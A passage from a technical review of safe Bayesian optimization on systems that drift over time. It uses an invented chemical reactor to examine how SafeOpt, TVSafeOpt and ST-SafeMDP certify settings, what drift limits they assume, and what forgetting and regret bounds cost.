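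Suppose the operators of the invented plant take one reading a day at the same feed rate, and the margin there falls by 0.05 a day. The readings have a noise standard deviation of 0.1. After 20 readings, the average true margin over the period is $0.05 \times 19/2 = 0.475$ above the margin on the last day. The standard error of the average reading is $0.1/\sqrt{20} = 0.022$, so the average reading overestimates the last day's margin by about 21 standard errors.

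| Daily readings | Average minus latest true margin | Standard error | Error in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.071 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.045 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.225 | 0.032 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 0.475 | 0.022 | 21 |
| 40 | 0.975 | 0.016 | 62 |

The Gaussian process fails in almost exactly the same way, because for repeated readings at one setting its posterior mean is nearly the plain average and its posterior standard deviation is nearly the standard error. A larger multiplier does not solve the problem. With a norm bound of 4.5, the proven formula gives a multiplier of about 8.2 after 20 readings, so the band extends 0.18 below the mean. If the margin falls from 0.9 on the first day to −0.05 on the twentieth, the mean is about 0.42 and the lower bound about 0.24, so even the practical version of SafeOpt certifies a feed rate at which the reactor is already overheating.

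The readings fall steadily and scatter around their average by about 0.3, three times the sensor noise. An engineer who plotted them would notice the change at once. But if the kernel and noise level are fixed in advance, as they are in many studies, the certification rule does not test for such a pattern.

An algorithm that knew a limit on the changes could in principle restore safety by adding the lemma's drift term to its confidence bounds, but this is unworkable on the invented plant. With 20 readings and a noise variance of 0.01, $\xi_{20}$ is at least 1,750. A daily fall of 0.05 has a norm of at least 0.05, so the norms of 20 falls add up to at least 1. The drift term is therefore at least 1,750, or 17,500 degrees, while the actual error is about five degrees. The lemma shows why old data is dangerous, but it is too loose to serve as a safety margin here. Iten and colleagues do not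 use it as one; they study how much reward a controller loses under drift, and their algorithms, which discard old data, have no safety certificate.

### Two plants with the same history

A better formula for the bounds would not solve the underlying problem. Suppose plant A never changes, and plant B is identical to A until the morning of day 100.

Any safe exploration algorithm running on plant A tries some feed rate on day 100. Plant B has the same safety function as plant A until that morning, when it changes so that this feed rate has a negative margin. With the same measurement noise, the two plants produce the same readings up to then. The algorithm chooses using only those readings, so it tries the same feed rate on both plants. The trial is safe on plant A, but the reactor overheats on plant B.

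Making some of the algorithm's choices random does not help, because plant B could change so that every feed rate becomes unsafe. The usual assumptions do not exclude plant B either. Its safety function can satisfy the norm bound and the Lipschitz constant both before and after the change, since those limit how the margin varies between settings on a given day, not from one day to the next.

The change could come on any day, not only day 100, so an algorithm that relied on shutting the plant down to stay safe would have to do so at the start and would learn nothing. Even this works only if the plant stays safe while shut down, which is also an assumption about change.

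So no algorithm can keep operating and guarantee safety on both plants unless it relies on an assumption that rules out plant B. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a 2021 survey, sorts impossibility theorems into five mechanisms, and arguments of this kind fall under indistinguishability.

The same reasoning explains why SafeOpt needs a limit on the norm or the slope even when the plant doesn't change. Without that limit, two unchanging plants could behave identically at every setting tried so far and differ at the next. Turchetta and colleagues say that ensuring safety is impossible without any prior knowledge of the safety function, for example if it may be discontinuous. Smoothness assumptions make it possible to infer from one setting what can happen at another, but if the plant changes, the proof also needs an assumption about how much its behavior can differ from one day to the next.

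Holzapfel and colleagues reach the same conclusion for controllers, calling safety guarantees under arbitrary changes "an ill-posed problem". Detecting changes does not solve this problem, because a detector can respond only to a reading taken after the change. On plant B, that reading comes from the trial that overheats the reactor. So besides reliable detection, Holzapfel and colleagues assume that the controller in use when a change occurs stays at least barely stable afterwards.

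Some assumptions about change are too weak to exclude plant B. Zhou and Shroff, and Iten and colleagues after them, assume a variation budget, which is a limit $P$ on the total change over all $T$ trials:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|g_{t+1} - g_t\|_k \le P$$

The budget covers both slow and abrupt changes, which Zhou and Shroff count as an advantage. For a safety guarantee this is a drawback, because the plant may use up the whole budget in one morning. A setting is therefore sure to stay safe only if its margin is larger than the remaining budget. Steady drift also exhausts any fixed budget. *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2022) points out that a fixed budget forces the changes to die away in the long run, while persistent change requires a budget that grows in proportion to time. If the invented plant loses 0.05 of margin a day, it needs a budget of at least 0.35 for the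 first week, which is more than the margin of 0.3 at the edge of the certified set.

### Whether physics or sensors can supply the missing limit

An engineer may object that plant B is unrealistic, because real cooling surfaces do not foul overnight and a reactor full of liquid cannot change temperature instantly. Physics seems to provide what the algorithms lack, a limit on how fast the plant can change.

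This reply is reasonable for slow processes. If fouling depends on well-understood chemistry and has never reduced the margin by more than 0.05 a day, a limit somewhat above that figure is defensible. But the limit is still an assumption about change, and the engineers have to justify it. Records of past fouling support it only if future fouling is similar, and a new feedstock could make the surfaces foul three times as fast.

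Engineers must also be able to supply the limit. The lemma of Iten and colleagues measures change in the RKHS norm, and Fiedler and colleagues found no usable bound on that norm even for a plant that does not change. A direct limit on how much the margin can fall per day is much easier to interpret. Li and colleagues assume a limit of this kind but concede that such constants are hard to estimate in practice.

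Abrupt faults, such as a pump stopping, a valve sticking or someone loading the wrong catalyst, are harder to allow for. The reactor's heat capacity limits how fast its temperature rises after such a fault, but the safety margin in these algorithms depends on the highest temperature reached in a whole trial, so the margin can fall from 1.5 to below zero between two trials. A limit on daily change large enough to include the fault would exceed the margin, and the algorithm could not certify any setting for even one more day.

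Sensors can shorten the period for which operators need a limit on change, from a day to perhaps a few minutes. A thermometer in the reactor gives the temperature at the current feed rate every second, so operators can notice a problem before the trial ends. If the temperature rises slowly enough, they can reduce the feed rate before the reactor reaches its temperature limit. They still need a limit on change for the time it takes to notice the rise and respond, and they need the response to work. The thermometer also gives the temperature only at the feed rate in use, so operators must still infer from older readings whether the other certified feed rates are safe.

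A sensor might instead measure the cause of the change, such as the temperature of the cooling water. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat such conditions as additional inputs to the safety function. Their theorem then requires at least one setting already known to be safe in every condition that occurs. Otherwise, they note, the plant could always enter a condition the algorithm knows too little about to choose safely. If no setting is known to be safe, they suggest stopping and asking an expert. The approach also assumes that the margin depends only on the setting and the measured conditions, so it would account for warmer river water but not for an unmeasured crack in a pipe.

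Sensors can drift too, which makes the two-plant problem harder. On plant C, the margin stays at 1.0 and the sensor is accurate. On plant D, the margin falls by 0.05 a day, while a sensor fault adds 0.05 a day to its readings. The two plants produce the same data throughout, so no analysis of the readings could distinguish them. After three weeks, plant D overheats while its sensor still shows ten degrees to spare. The operators could discover the difference only by inspecting the plant or using a second instrument without the same fault.

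## Assuming a limit on how fast things change

Engineers often know that their plant changes slowly, even if they can't predict how. If the safety margin can fall by at most 0.05 a day, a margin of 1.0 today leaves at least 0.5 in ten days. Li and colleagues' algorithm, TVSafeOpt, adds this reasoning to SafeOpt. An older algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, does the same for systems that move from state to state. Both treat the margin as a function of the setting and the date, and need someone to supply the limit on how fast it can change.

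### A kernel for setting and time

To make a reading's age matter, the model needs a kernel that compares dates as well as settings. For a safety function $g(x,t)$, the usual choice multiplies a kernel over settings by a kernel over time:

$$k\big((x,t),(x',t')\big) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\cdot 4^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{2\,\ell_T^2}\right)$$

The time length scale $\ell_T$ determines how quickly readings lose their relevance. With $\ell_T = 15$ days, the margins at one feed rate have a correlation of 0.61 across fifteen days and 0.14 across thirty. Suppose the operators of the invented plant read a margin of 1.5 at a feed rate of 4 on day 0 and then take no more readings. The model's estimate for that same feed rate changes as follows:

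| Day | Mean $\mu$ | Std. deviation $\sigma$ | $\mu - 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.91 | −1.21 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.99 | −1.78 |

Without the time factor, the values for day 0 would hold forever. The mean falls back to zero because the model defaults to an average margin of zero wherever it has no relevant data. It would fall even if the plant were improving, so it is not a forecast of wear.

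New readings also outweigh old ones in the model with time. If the operators read 1.5 on day 0 and 1.0 on day 10, a model that ignores time weights the two readings equally and estimates the current margin at 1.24. The model with time gives the new reading a weight of 0.97 and the old one 0.02, so it estimates about 1.0.

A kernel of this kind already limits how fast the safety function can change. A safety function with a norm of at most $B$ changes by at most $B/\ell_T$ per day at any fixed setting, by the inequality that Fiedler restated for settings. With $B = 4.5$ and a length scale of 15 days, the limit is 0.3 per day. A limit of 0.05 per day would require a length scale of 90 days or a much smaller norm. The norm now describes the function over the whole campaign, and it can only grow as the campaign gets longer.

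Multiplying the two kernels has a drawback. Fouling lowers the margin at every feed rate, but under the product kernel a low reading at 4 has little effect on the estimate at 10. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, add two terms:

$$k = k_s(x,x') + k_t(t,t') + \hat k_s(x,x')\,\hat k_t(t,t')$$

The first term represents lasting differences between settings, the second represents changes that affect all settings at once, and the product represents local changes.

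With a length scale of 15 days, the product kernel does not use last winter's readings, and the three-term kernel uses them only to estimate the part of the margin that never changes. A periodic kernel, which assigns a high correlation to dates exactly a year apart, would also use them to estimate how winter differs from summer. It assumes that this winter will resemble the last one, which is a stronger assumption than a limit on how fast the margin changes.

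### How TVSafeOpt updates its certificates

Li and colleagues also directly require a limit on how fast the safety function changes. This limit, $L(t)$, is the most that the function can change, at any setting, between day $t$ and day $t+1$. Here $L_x$ denotes the Lipschitz constant over settings, to distinguish it from $L(t)$.

Each round starts with the interval $Q_t(x)$ that the model gives for today's margin. TVSafeOpt takes yesterday's interval, widens it at both ends by the most the margin could have changed overnight, and intersects the result with the new one:

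$$C_t(x) = \big[\ell_{t-1}(x) - L(t-1),\ u_{t-1}(x) + L(t-1)\big] \cap Q_t(x)$$

It then certifies settings as SafeOpt does, but with an extra deduction:

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \big\{x' \in D : \ell_t(x) - L_x\,d(x,x') - L(t) \ge 0\big\}$$

Deducting $L(t)$ allows for changes over the coming day. A setting that passes has a margin of at least $L(t)$ today, so it will still be safe tomorrow. If there are several constraints, a setting must pass for each one. TVSafeOpt then tries the expander or potential maximizer with the widest interval, as SafeOpt does.

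Widening removes the contradiction that drift creates in SafeOpt. In the earlier example, SafeOpt kept only the narrow overlap between a spring interval and a lower autumn one. At 0.05 a day, half a year widens the spring interval by about 9 in each direction, so the overlap becomes the whole autumn interval. Widening also makes the search return to neglected settings, because their intervals grow every day until one of them is the widest candidate.

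The certified set can now shrink. If it becomes empty, TVSafeOpt stops because it has no setting left to propose, so the operators need a way to shut down the plant that is safe without a certificate.

### How long a certificate lasts

If the lower bound at a feed rate of 4 is 1.0 on day 0, the drift limit is 0.05 a day and there are no further readings, the lower bound after $n$ days is $1.0 - 0.05n$. TVSafeOpt subtracts another 0.05 as the reserve and divides what remains by the Lipschitz constant of 0.5 to find how far the certificate extends.

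| Day | Lower bound at $x = 4$ | After the reserve | Certified feed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 2.1 to 5.9 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 2.6 to 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 3.1 to 4.9 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0 | 4 only |
| 20 | 0 | −0.05 | none |

The calculation uses only the bound carried forward from day 0. The model's own interval could give a higher bound, but with a time length scale of 15 days it does not. With the multiplier of 4.9 that produced the bound of 1.0, the model's lower bound at $x = 4$ would be negative by day 5. The certificate therefore remains valid two weeks longer with the explicit drift limit than it would with the kernel alone.

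In general, a lower bound $\ell$ at one setting certifies another at distance $r$ for the last time on day

$$n = \frac{\ell - L_x\,r}{L(t)} - 1$$

if $L(t)$ is the same every day, with fractions rounded down. To keep feed rates from 3 to 5 certified using readings at 4 alone, the operators need a reading that is never more than nine days old. To keep the range from 2.2 to 5.8, it can be only one day old. The range loses $0.05/0.5 = 0.1$ units at each end every day, and new readings have to win back that ground before they can extend it. The burden is heaviest at the edge of the safe region, where a lower bound of 0.1 lasts a single day.

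These intervals hold only if each new reading restores the bound to 1.0. If the margin is actually falling by 0.05 a day, new readings will show the fall, and only maintenance will restore the margin.

SafeOpt measures the candidate whose outcome is most uncertain now. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer (2024), in *Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes*, instead choose measurements that reduce the model's variance over both current and future states, for systems with drift or seasonal change. On a plant where every certificate expires, a reading's value depends partly on how long it stays useful.

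Because $L(t)$ can differ from day to day, engineers can allow for a scheduled change. Suppose the plant will switch to a new feedstock after day 8, which could reduce the margin by up to 0.4. On day 8 the lower bound at $x = 4$ is 0.6, the reserve is 0.4, and TVSafeOpt certifies only feed rates from 3.6 to 4.4. On day 9 the bound is 0.2 and the range is 3.7 to 4.3. If the bound on day 8 had been below 0.4, TVSafeOpt would have stopped before the switch.

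### The safety theorem and the optimality theorem

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting in $S_t$ has a margin of at least zero at every time $t$. The proof restores the step that failed for SafeOpt on a drifting plant. If yesterday's interval contained yesterday's margin, the widened interval contains today's. For any setting $x$ certified by another setting $z$,

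$$g_t(x) \ge g_t(z) - L_x\,d(z,x) \ge \ell_t(z) - L_x\,d(z,x) \ge L(t) \ge 0$$

The theorem requires valid values for $L_x$, $L(t)$, the noise level and the norm of the safety function over setting and time. It also requires a safe set, but only at time zero. Li and colleagues formally assume that the initial margins are positive, but their proof uses the slightly stronger condition that these margins are at least $L(0)$.

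TVSafeOpt improves on earlier methods by relying on the drift limit, so it needs a known safe setting only once, at the start. According to Li and colleagues, previous extensions of SafeOpt and GoOSE with kernels over time need one at every moment. Stenger and colleagues describe one such method, by König and colleagues, who used it in 2021 to tune a simulated rotating drive whose damping drifted steadily.

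The theorem on performance is much weaker and applies only if the performance and safety functions stop changing for a while. Let $\bar L$ be an upper bound on the sum of all the daily limits. Then, by trial $t^*$, TVSafeOpt finds a setting whose performance is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the region $\bar R_{\varepsilon + \bar L}(S_0)$. This region contains the settings that safe steps could reach if every margin were smaller by $\varepsilon + \bar L$.

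Both the region and the deadline cause problems. On the invented plant, a limit of 0.05 per day over 28 days gives $\bar L = 1.4$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a true margin of 1.5 at $x = 4$, the reachable region shrinks to the initial safe set, so the theorem guarantees only the performance of the plant's starting feed rate. To get a smaller $\bar L$, engineers would have to know in advance when the plant will barely change and set $L(t)$ close to zero for that period.

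The deadline $t^*$ is the first trial at which $t/(\beta_t^2\gamma_t)$ reaches the same threshold as in SafeOpt's theorem, about 5,400 for 30 reachable feed rates and an accuracy of one degree. With a kernel over time, this may never happen. Readings 45 days apart are almost uncorrelated under a 15-day length scale, so each such reading adds about 2.3 units of information however long the campaign has run. This makes $\gamma_t$ at least $0.05t$, and $\beta_t^2$ is at least $4.5^2 \approx 20$, so the ratio never exceeds 1. This is true even if the plant has stopped changing, because the kernel still discounts old readings.

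### The moving disc and the gas compressors

The first experiment is the earlier example of the safe disc that moves away and returns. Li and colleagues searched a 100-by-100 grid of settings, with a time length scale of 15 steps for the safety function. TVSafeOpt detected at steps 30 and 170 that its starting point had become unsafe. A version of SafeOpt that restarts after detecting a change identified this at step 30 but not at step 170.

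The second experiment simulates a station of three gas compressors in parallel. Each day the algorithm chooses one of 216,000 combinations of flows through the machines to minimize power consumption. Demand, the pressure head and the wear of the machines follow recorded data. Six safety functions keep each compressor's flow between lower and upper limits that change with the pressure head, and a seventh requires the total flow to cover a set share of demand.

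The table gives averages relative to ordinary SafeOpt, over five runs for the disc and ten for the compressors. Coverage is the share of the truly safe settings that the algorithm certified, and regret is the total shortfall in performance.

| | Disc, SafeOpt with restarts | Disc, TVSafeOpt | Compressors, TVSafeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe settings in the certified set | −84.4% | −99.99% | −70.4% |
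| Coverage | −30.9% | −21.0% | −39.3% |
| Cumulative regret | −73.6% | −66.9% | +42.1% |

TVSafeOpt was safer than SafeOpt on both the disc and the compressors, but it performed better on the disc and worse on the compressors. Li and colleagues attribute its higher regret on the compressors to its smaller certified set and to performance functions that changed a lot from one day to the next. The first row counts unsafe settings that an algorithm certified, whether or not it tried them, so it doesn't show how many trials were unsafe.

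The compressor result also conflicts with the safety theorem, under which most runs should have had no unsafe settings in the certified set. TVSafeOpt had 96.8% fewer violations than an optimizer that used straight-line approximations of the compressors' limits, with a standard deviation of one percentage point across the ten runs. The remaining violations therefore cannot come from a single unlucky run, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed.

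The likely explanation is that the experiments used a different version of the algorithm. Li and colleagues describe a variant without Lipschitz constants, which certifies every setting whose lower bound is at least zero today:

$$S_t = \{x \in D : \ell_t(x) \ge 0\}$$

The paper lists the grids, noise levels and length scales for both experiments, but gives no values for $L_x$, $L(t)$ or the multiplier. It describes the modifications as "necessary for practical implementation".

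The published proof does not cover this variant, but a shorter argument does. If the interval contains today's margin and its lower end is at least zero, the setting is safe today. The widening step also uses $L(t)$, so to avoid Lipschitz constants completely, the variant must take the interval from the model alone. Safety then depends only on the norm bound, the length scales and the multiplier. The variant keeps no reserve for the next day, and the proof of near-optimality no longer applies.

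The time length scales for the compressors were 70 and 80 days. Length scales this long suit smooth changes over months, such as wear, but probably not daily changes in demand. This may explain some of the violations, although the experiments did not isolate the cause. The experiments are good evidence that a kernel over time reduces stale certificates, but they hardly test the guarantee that comes from $L(t)$.

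### Keeping a next move on changing ground

SafeMDP checks that each new state has a path back to an older safe set, but if the terrain changes, that set may be unsafe by the time the robot returns. ST-SafeMDP, the algorithm of Wachi and colleagues, instead requires that the robot be able to move into the next safe set.

The algorithm keeps a separate confidence interval for each state on each date. It can intersect intervals for the same date without widening them, since a margin on a past date cannot change. To certify a state for the present, it takes a lower bound from the previous time step and subtracts $L_s$ for each unit of distance and $L_t$ for the time step.

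The definition of a safe state then runs into a circle. Today's safe set $\hat S_t$ depends on tomorrow's, $\hat S_{t+1}$, which depends on the day after. Wachi and colleagues break the circle by replacing $\hat S_{t+1}$ with a cautious substitute, the states whose margins will stay above zero for two steps even at the fastest possible rate of change. With the safety threshold at zero, it is

$$G = \big\{s : \ell_t(t-1,s') - L_s\,d(s,s') - 2L_t \ge 0 \ \text{for some } s' \in \hat S_{t-1}\big\}$$

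A state joins $\hat S_t$ if its margin is sufficient now, the robot can reach it in one move, and it either belongs to $G$ or has an action that leads into $G$. Among the states one move away, the algorithm prefers expanders and picks the one with the highest weighted sum of expected margin and uncertainty. A high expected margin makes it likely that the state will still be safe some steps later.

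The substitute uses conservative margins but doesn't check for dead ends. In the flooded basement, the robot can drop from A into the trench at D, but the only way out is through E to the ramp at F. Suppose the water rises by at most 1 cm per move and the lower bound at A is 12 cm. The margin is at least $12 - 5 - 1 = 6$ cm at D after one move, and at least $12 - 10 - 2 = 0$ cm at E after two. D therefore passes the test, although SafeMDP rejected it because nobody had certified F. If F is too deep, the robot will be stuck in the trench as the water rises.

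Wachi and colleagues prove that a move to a state chosen from the certified sets is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their theorem does not guarantee that the sets will still contain a state to move to, so it does not establish their claim that the test lets the robot avoid having no state to move to. Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that their approach reduces the possibility of getting stuck.

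ST-SafeMDP was tested on 100 random grids and on a simulated solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole. The lunar map covers one square kilometre in 10-metre squares, and a square counts as safe while it is bright enough. Straight-line interpolation between five images from a lunar orbiter gave 200 time steps over about 15 days.

| Method | Random grids: failures | Moon: unsafe actions | Moon: precision | Moon: recall |
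|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-SafeMDP | 0 of 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Kernel without the product term | 25 of 100 | 14 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Kernel without time | 36 of 100 | 17 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Exploration without a safety rule | 100 of 100 | 55 | n/a | n/a |

Precision is the share of certified states that were safe, and recall is the share of safe states that the algorithm certified. ST-SafeMDP had perfect precision but missed three quarters of the safe states. Ignoring time did not improve recall, because the outdated model also missed areas that had become safe.

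The test conditions favored the assumed limit on the rate of change. Wachi and colleagues generated the random grids with a rate of change of 0.1 per step and gave the algorithm the same value as $L_t$. On the Moon they set $L_t$ to 0.01, a limit that would have been exceeded if a square had gone from full shade to full sun between two images. They also fixed the multiplier of $\sigma$ at about 1.4, well below what the theorem requires. The lunar result comes from one map, so the absence of unsafe actions there is weak evidence about the failure rate elsewhere.

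ST-SafeMDP lets the margins change but not the transitions, so its proof, like SafeMDP's, does not cover a ramp that washes out. Wachi and colleagues also exclude hazards that emerge suddenly between one step and the next.

### Choosing the limit

In both algorithms the engineers supply the drift limit, and the data do little to correct a bad choice. Suppose they set $L(t)$ to 0.05 on the invented plant, but the margin falls by 0.08 a day. In the worst case, the true margin at $x = 4$ on day 0 equals the lower bound of 1.0. The reactor then overheats from day 13, but TVSafeOpt still certifies the setting as safe until day 19, when the temperature is five degrees over its limit.

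Daily readings would not prevent this, because of a formula that Li and colleagues derive in their proof. Today's lower bound is the higher of two numbers, the old bound carried forward and the bound from the current model:

$$\ell_t(x) = \max\big\{\ell_{t-1}(x) - L(t-1),\ \mu_{t-1}(x) - \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\big\}$$

On day 10 the true margin is 0.2. If fresh readings give an interval from −0.3 to 0.7, the lower bound carried forward from day 0 is still 0.5, so TVSafeOpt's intersection runs from 0.5 to 0.7 and excludes the true margin. With fresh intervals of this width, the intersection first becomes empty on day 17, four days after the reactor began to overheat. An operator who compared each new reading with the old bound could become suspicious earlier, but that comparison is a form of change detection, which is not part of the algorithm.

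The one-day reserve gives some protection if the true rate of change is higher than the assumed one. A bound that is $n$ days old remains safe as long as the true rate is no more than $(n+1)/n$ times the assumed rate. This limit is double the assumed rate after one day but only 10% above it after ten days.

Setting the limit too high is safe but expensive. With a lower bound of 1.0 at $x = 4$ and no new readings, the certificate depends on the limit as follows:

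| Assumed limit per day | Certified feed rates on day 0 | Last day on which $x = 4$ is certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.04 to 5.96 | 49 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 to 5.9 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 2.2 to 5.8 | 9 |
| 0.20 | 2.4 to 5.6 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 3 to 5 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 4 only | 0 |

Raising the limit hardly changes the range on the first day until the limit becomes large, but it shortens the lifetime in proportion. An engineer who doubles the limit for extra caution has to measure about twice as often. Li and colleagues likewise note that a tighter limit reduces the loss of performance.

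Their assumption pushes the limit up further because it requires $L(t)$ to hold at every setting in the search space, including settings that the algorithm will never try. In the example of the moving disc, margins at the far corners of the grid change by nearly 0.4 per step when the disc moves fastest, while margins inside the disc change by at most about 0.13. The highest margin anywhere is 1, so a reserve of nearly 0.4 would exclude more than a third of the safe disc at those moments. The safety proof uses the limit only for certified settings, so a version with a separate limit for the safe region would exclude fewer safe settings.

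The same $L(t)$ has to cover the performance function and every constraint. If a plant's temperature margin drifts by 0.05 a day but its demand constraint can jump by 1.0, the common limit is 1.0 and the temperature certificates become invalid immediately. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* gives each constraint its own Lipschitz constant over settings, and each could similarly have its own limit on change over time. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) uses one constant for simplicity but notes that individual ones are possible.

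Some advice exists on finding such constants, but it covers variation between settings, not over time. Stenger and colleagues suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* argues that an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant is an intuitive requirement and that the constant can generally be approximated from data. An engineer can estimate how steeply the margin varies between settings by measuring several of them, at least within the safe region, but cannot measure today how fast the margin will be falling next month. Stenger and colleagues also warn that prior knowledge about change over time is not always available or reliable.

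### Putting the limit back into the kernel

*Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) describes a method that does not use Lipschitz constants. It considers several controllers that share one performance measure, where each observes only its neighbours' settings. Adjustments that a controller cannot observe appear as drift. Each controller therefore models performance as a function of time and the settings it can observe, and uses the model to forecast one step ahead before deciding which settings are safe.

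Safety depends on an assumed bound on the norm under a purpose-built kernel. Tokmak and colleagues expected the controllers to start cautiously, explore widely in the middle of the run and settle down towards the end. Over a run of $T$ trials, their time kernel is therefore

$$k_T(t,t') = k_{\text{smooth}}(t,t') + \frac{\min(t,t')\,\min(T-t,\,T-t')}{T^2}\;k_{\text{rough}}(t,t')$$

The fraction is zero at both ends of the run and largest halfway through, so the model assumes that any abrupt changes will come mainly in the middle. This serves as a schedule for $L(t)$, but engineers would find it harder to check, because they can compare a limit of half a degree a day with maintenance records but not a norm bound of 5 under this kernel.

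In a simulated convoy, four trucks tuned how strongly they reacted to the gaps between vehicles while following a leader at 30 metres per second. They improved their spacing over 50 two-minute trials without a crash. In a separate test with eight controllers, the method stayed above the safety threshold and improved performance more than a version that did not account for time.

Tokmak and colleagues support the method with simulations but do not prove that it keeps the whole group safe. One obstacle to such a proof is that each controller certifies a combination of its own and its neighbours' settings but applies only its own part. The neighbours usually choose their own settings, so the combination that runs may be one that no controller has certified.

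## Discarding old data and detecting changes

TVSafeOpt needs engineers to state in advance how fast the margin can change. Engineers who can't may instead discard readings past a certain age, or keep every reading until a new one contradicts the model. Researchers designed most algorithms of both kinds to keep performance high on a changing system, and only a few of these algorithms address safety.

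### Resets, sliding windows and gradual forgetting

A reset deletes all the readings at fixed intervals and restarts the algorithm. A sliding window keeps only the latest $w$ readings. Gradual forgetting keeps all the readings but gives older ones less weight, as a kernel over time does.

Each method trades errors from drift against errors from noise. Suppose the operators of the invented plant read the margin at one feed rate every day, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and use the average of the last $w$ readings as their estimate for tomorrow. If the margin falls by $d$ a day, this average is too high by $d(w+1)/2$, and noise adds a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt{w}$. The combined error (root mean square) in degrees is:

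| Readings kept | Margin falls 0.5 degrees a day | Margin falls 0.05 degrees a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

The best window is two readings for the faster drift and about ten for the slower one, so it depends on the rate of drift, which the engineers did not know.

A window shortens the dangerous period after an abrupt change but does not remove it. In the earlier pump fault example, the practical version of SafeOpt withdrew the certificate only after eleven overheated trials. With a window of ten readings, it would have done so after five.

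Forgetting also shrinks the certified safe set, because settings lose their certification when the readings that supported it are discarded. After a full reset, only the initial safe set remains, and the reset does not check whether that set is still safe. One remedy is to keep measuring a trusted setting. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) uses a version of SafeOpt that gives older calibration data less weight and alternates between SafeOpt's choices and a standard policy, such as the usual medical treatment. Results from the standard policy keep the calibration data fresh. On the invented plant, every second trial would return to a feed rate of 4, leaving half as many trials for exploration.

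Using only the most recent data can be enough where an occasional bad trial does little harm. In *Data Driven Drift Correction For Complex Optical Systems*, Mishra, Seaberg and colleagues (2025) simulated an X-ray instrument that splits a beam in two and must keep both halves overlapping to within about a micrometre for hours. Operators of the real instrument have to interrupt data collection about every ten minutes to check the overlap. An optimizer that used only the last 40 samples, a window the researchers chose by hand, kept the beam within one micrometre in over 80% of samples under steady drift and in almost 80% after a sudden jump. An X-ray experiment loses some data when about one sample in five misses the target, but that failure rate would be unacceptable for a reactor's temperature limit.

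### What persistent drift costs

Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, worked out how much performance an optimizer must lose when the system never stops changing. A bandit problem is one of repeated choice in which each choice reveals only its own reward. In their model, the performance function mixes with a fresh random function after every round:

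$$f_{t+1}(x) = \sqrt{1-r}\,f_t(x) + \sqrt{r}\,h_{t+1}(x)$$

Each $h_t$ is an independent draw from the same Gaussian process. The rate of change $r$ ranges from 0, where the function never changes, to 1, where each round has an unrelated function. The correlation between the function's values at the same point $n$ rounds apart is $(1-r)^{n/2}$, which for $r = 0.03$ falls to one half after about 45 rounds.

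They analysed two algorithms, both of which try the setting with the highest upper confidence bound. One resets its data at fixed intervals, and the other forgets gradually by including the correlation in its kernel. With $r = 0.03$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, if a setting is measured every round, the second algorithm gives its latest reading a weight of about 0.78, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that 0.03.

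Regret here is the shortfall from the best setting in the current round. The average regret per round can fall to zero on an unchanging system, but Bogunovic and colleagues prove that under persistent drift its expected value is at least proportional to $r$ for every algorithm. This holds even for an algorithm that is given the whole function after each round, because the best setting may have moved by the next round.

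The upper bounds proven for the algorithms' regret are much higher than this minimum. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (Mandl and Kekkonen, 2026) narrowed the gap. The table gives the results for a squared exponential kernel, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Average regret per round | Reduction if drift is ten times slower |
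|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any algorithm (2016) | $r$ | 10-fold |
| Periodic resets (2016) | $r^{1/8}$ | 1.3-fold |
| Gradual forgetting (2016) | $r^{1/6}$ | 1.5-fold |
| Gradual forgetting (August 2026) | $r^{1/4}$ | 1.8-fold |

The 2016 analysis also required the multiplier of $\sigma$ to grow throughout the campaign, so the bound on average regret slowly grew too. Mandl and Kekkonen prove their result for a constant multiplier. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the best multipliers were about 1.5, 2.1 and 2.5 for $r$ of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The best multiplier is larger when drift is slower because readings stay useful for longer, which makes exploration more worthwhile.

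A constant multiplier is enough because the proof still holds even if the confidence bounds fail in a small share of rounds. The loss in each such round is at most the difference between the best and worst settings, so rare failures hardly affect the average loss. This argument does not work for a safety certificate, because a single failure may overheat the reactor. The drift model also sets no limit on how much the margin can change in one round. With $r = 0.03$ and a prior standard deviation of ten degrees, the margin at a given setting changes by more than 3.4 degrees in about one round in 20, and occasionally by much more.

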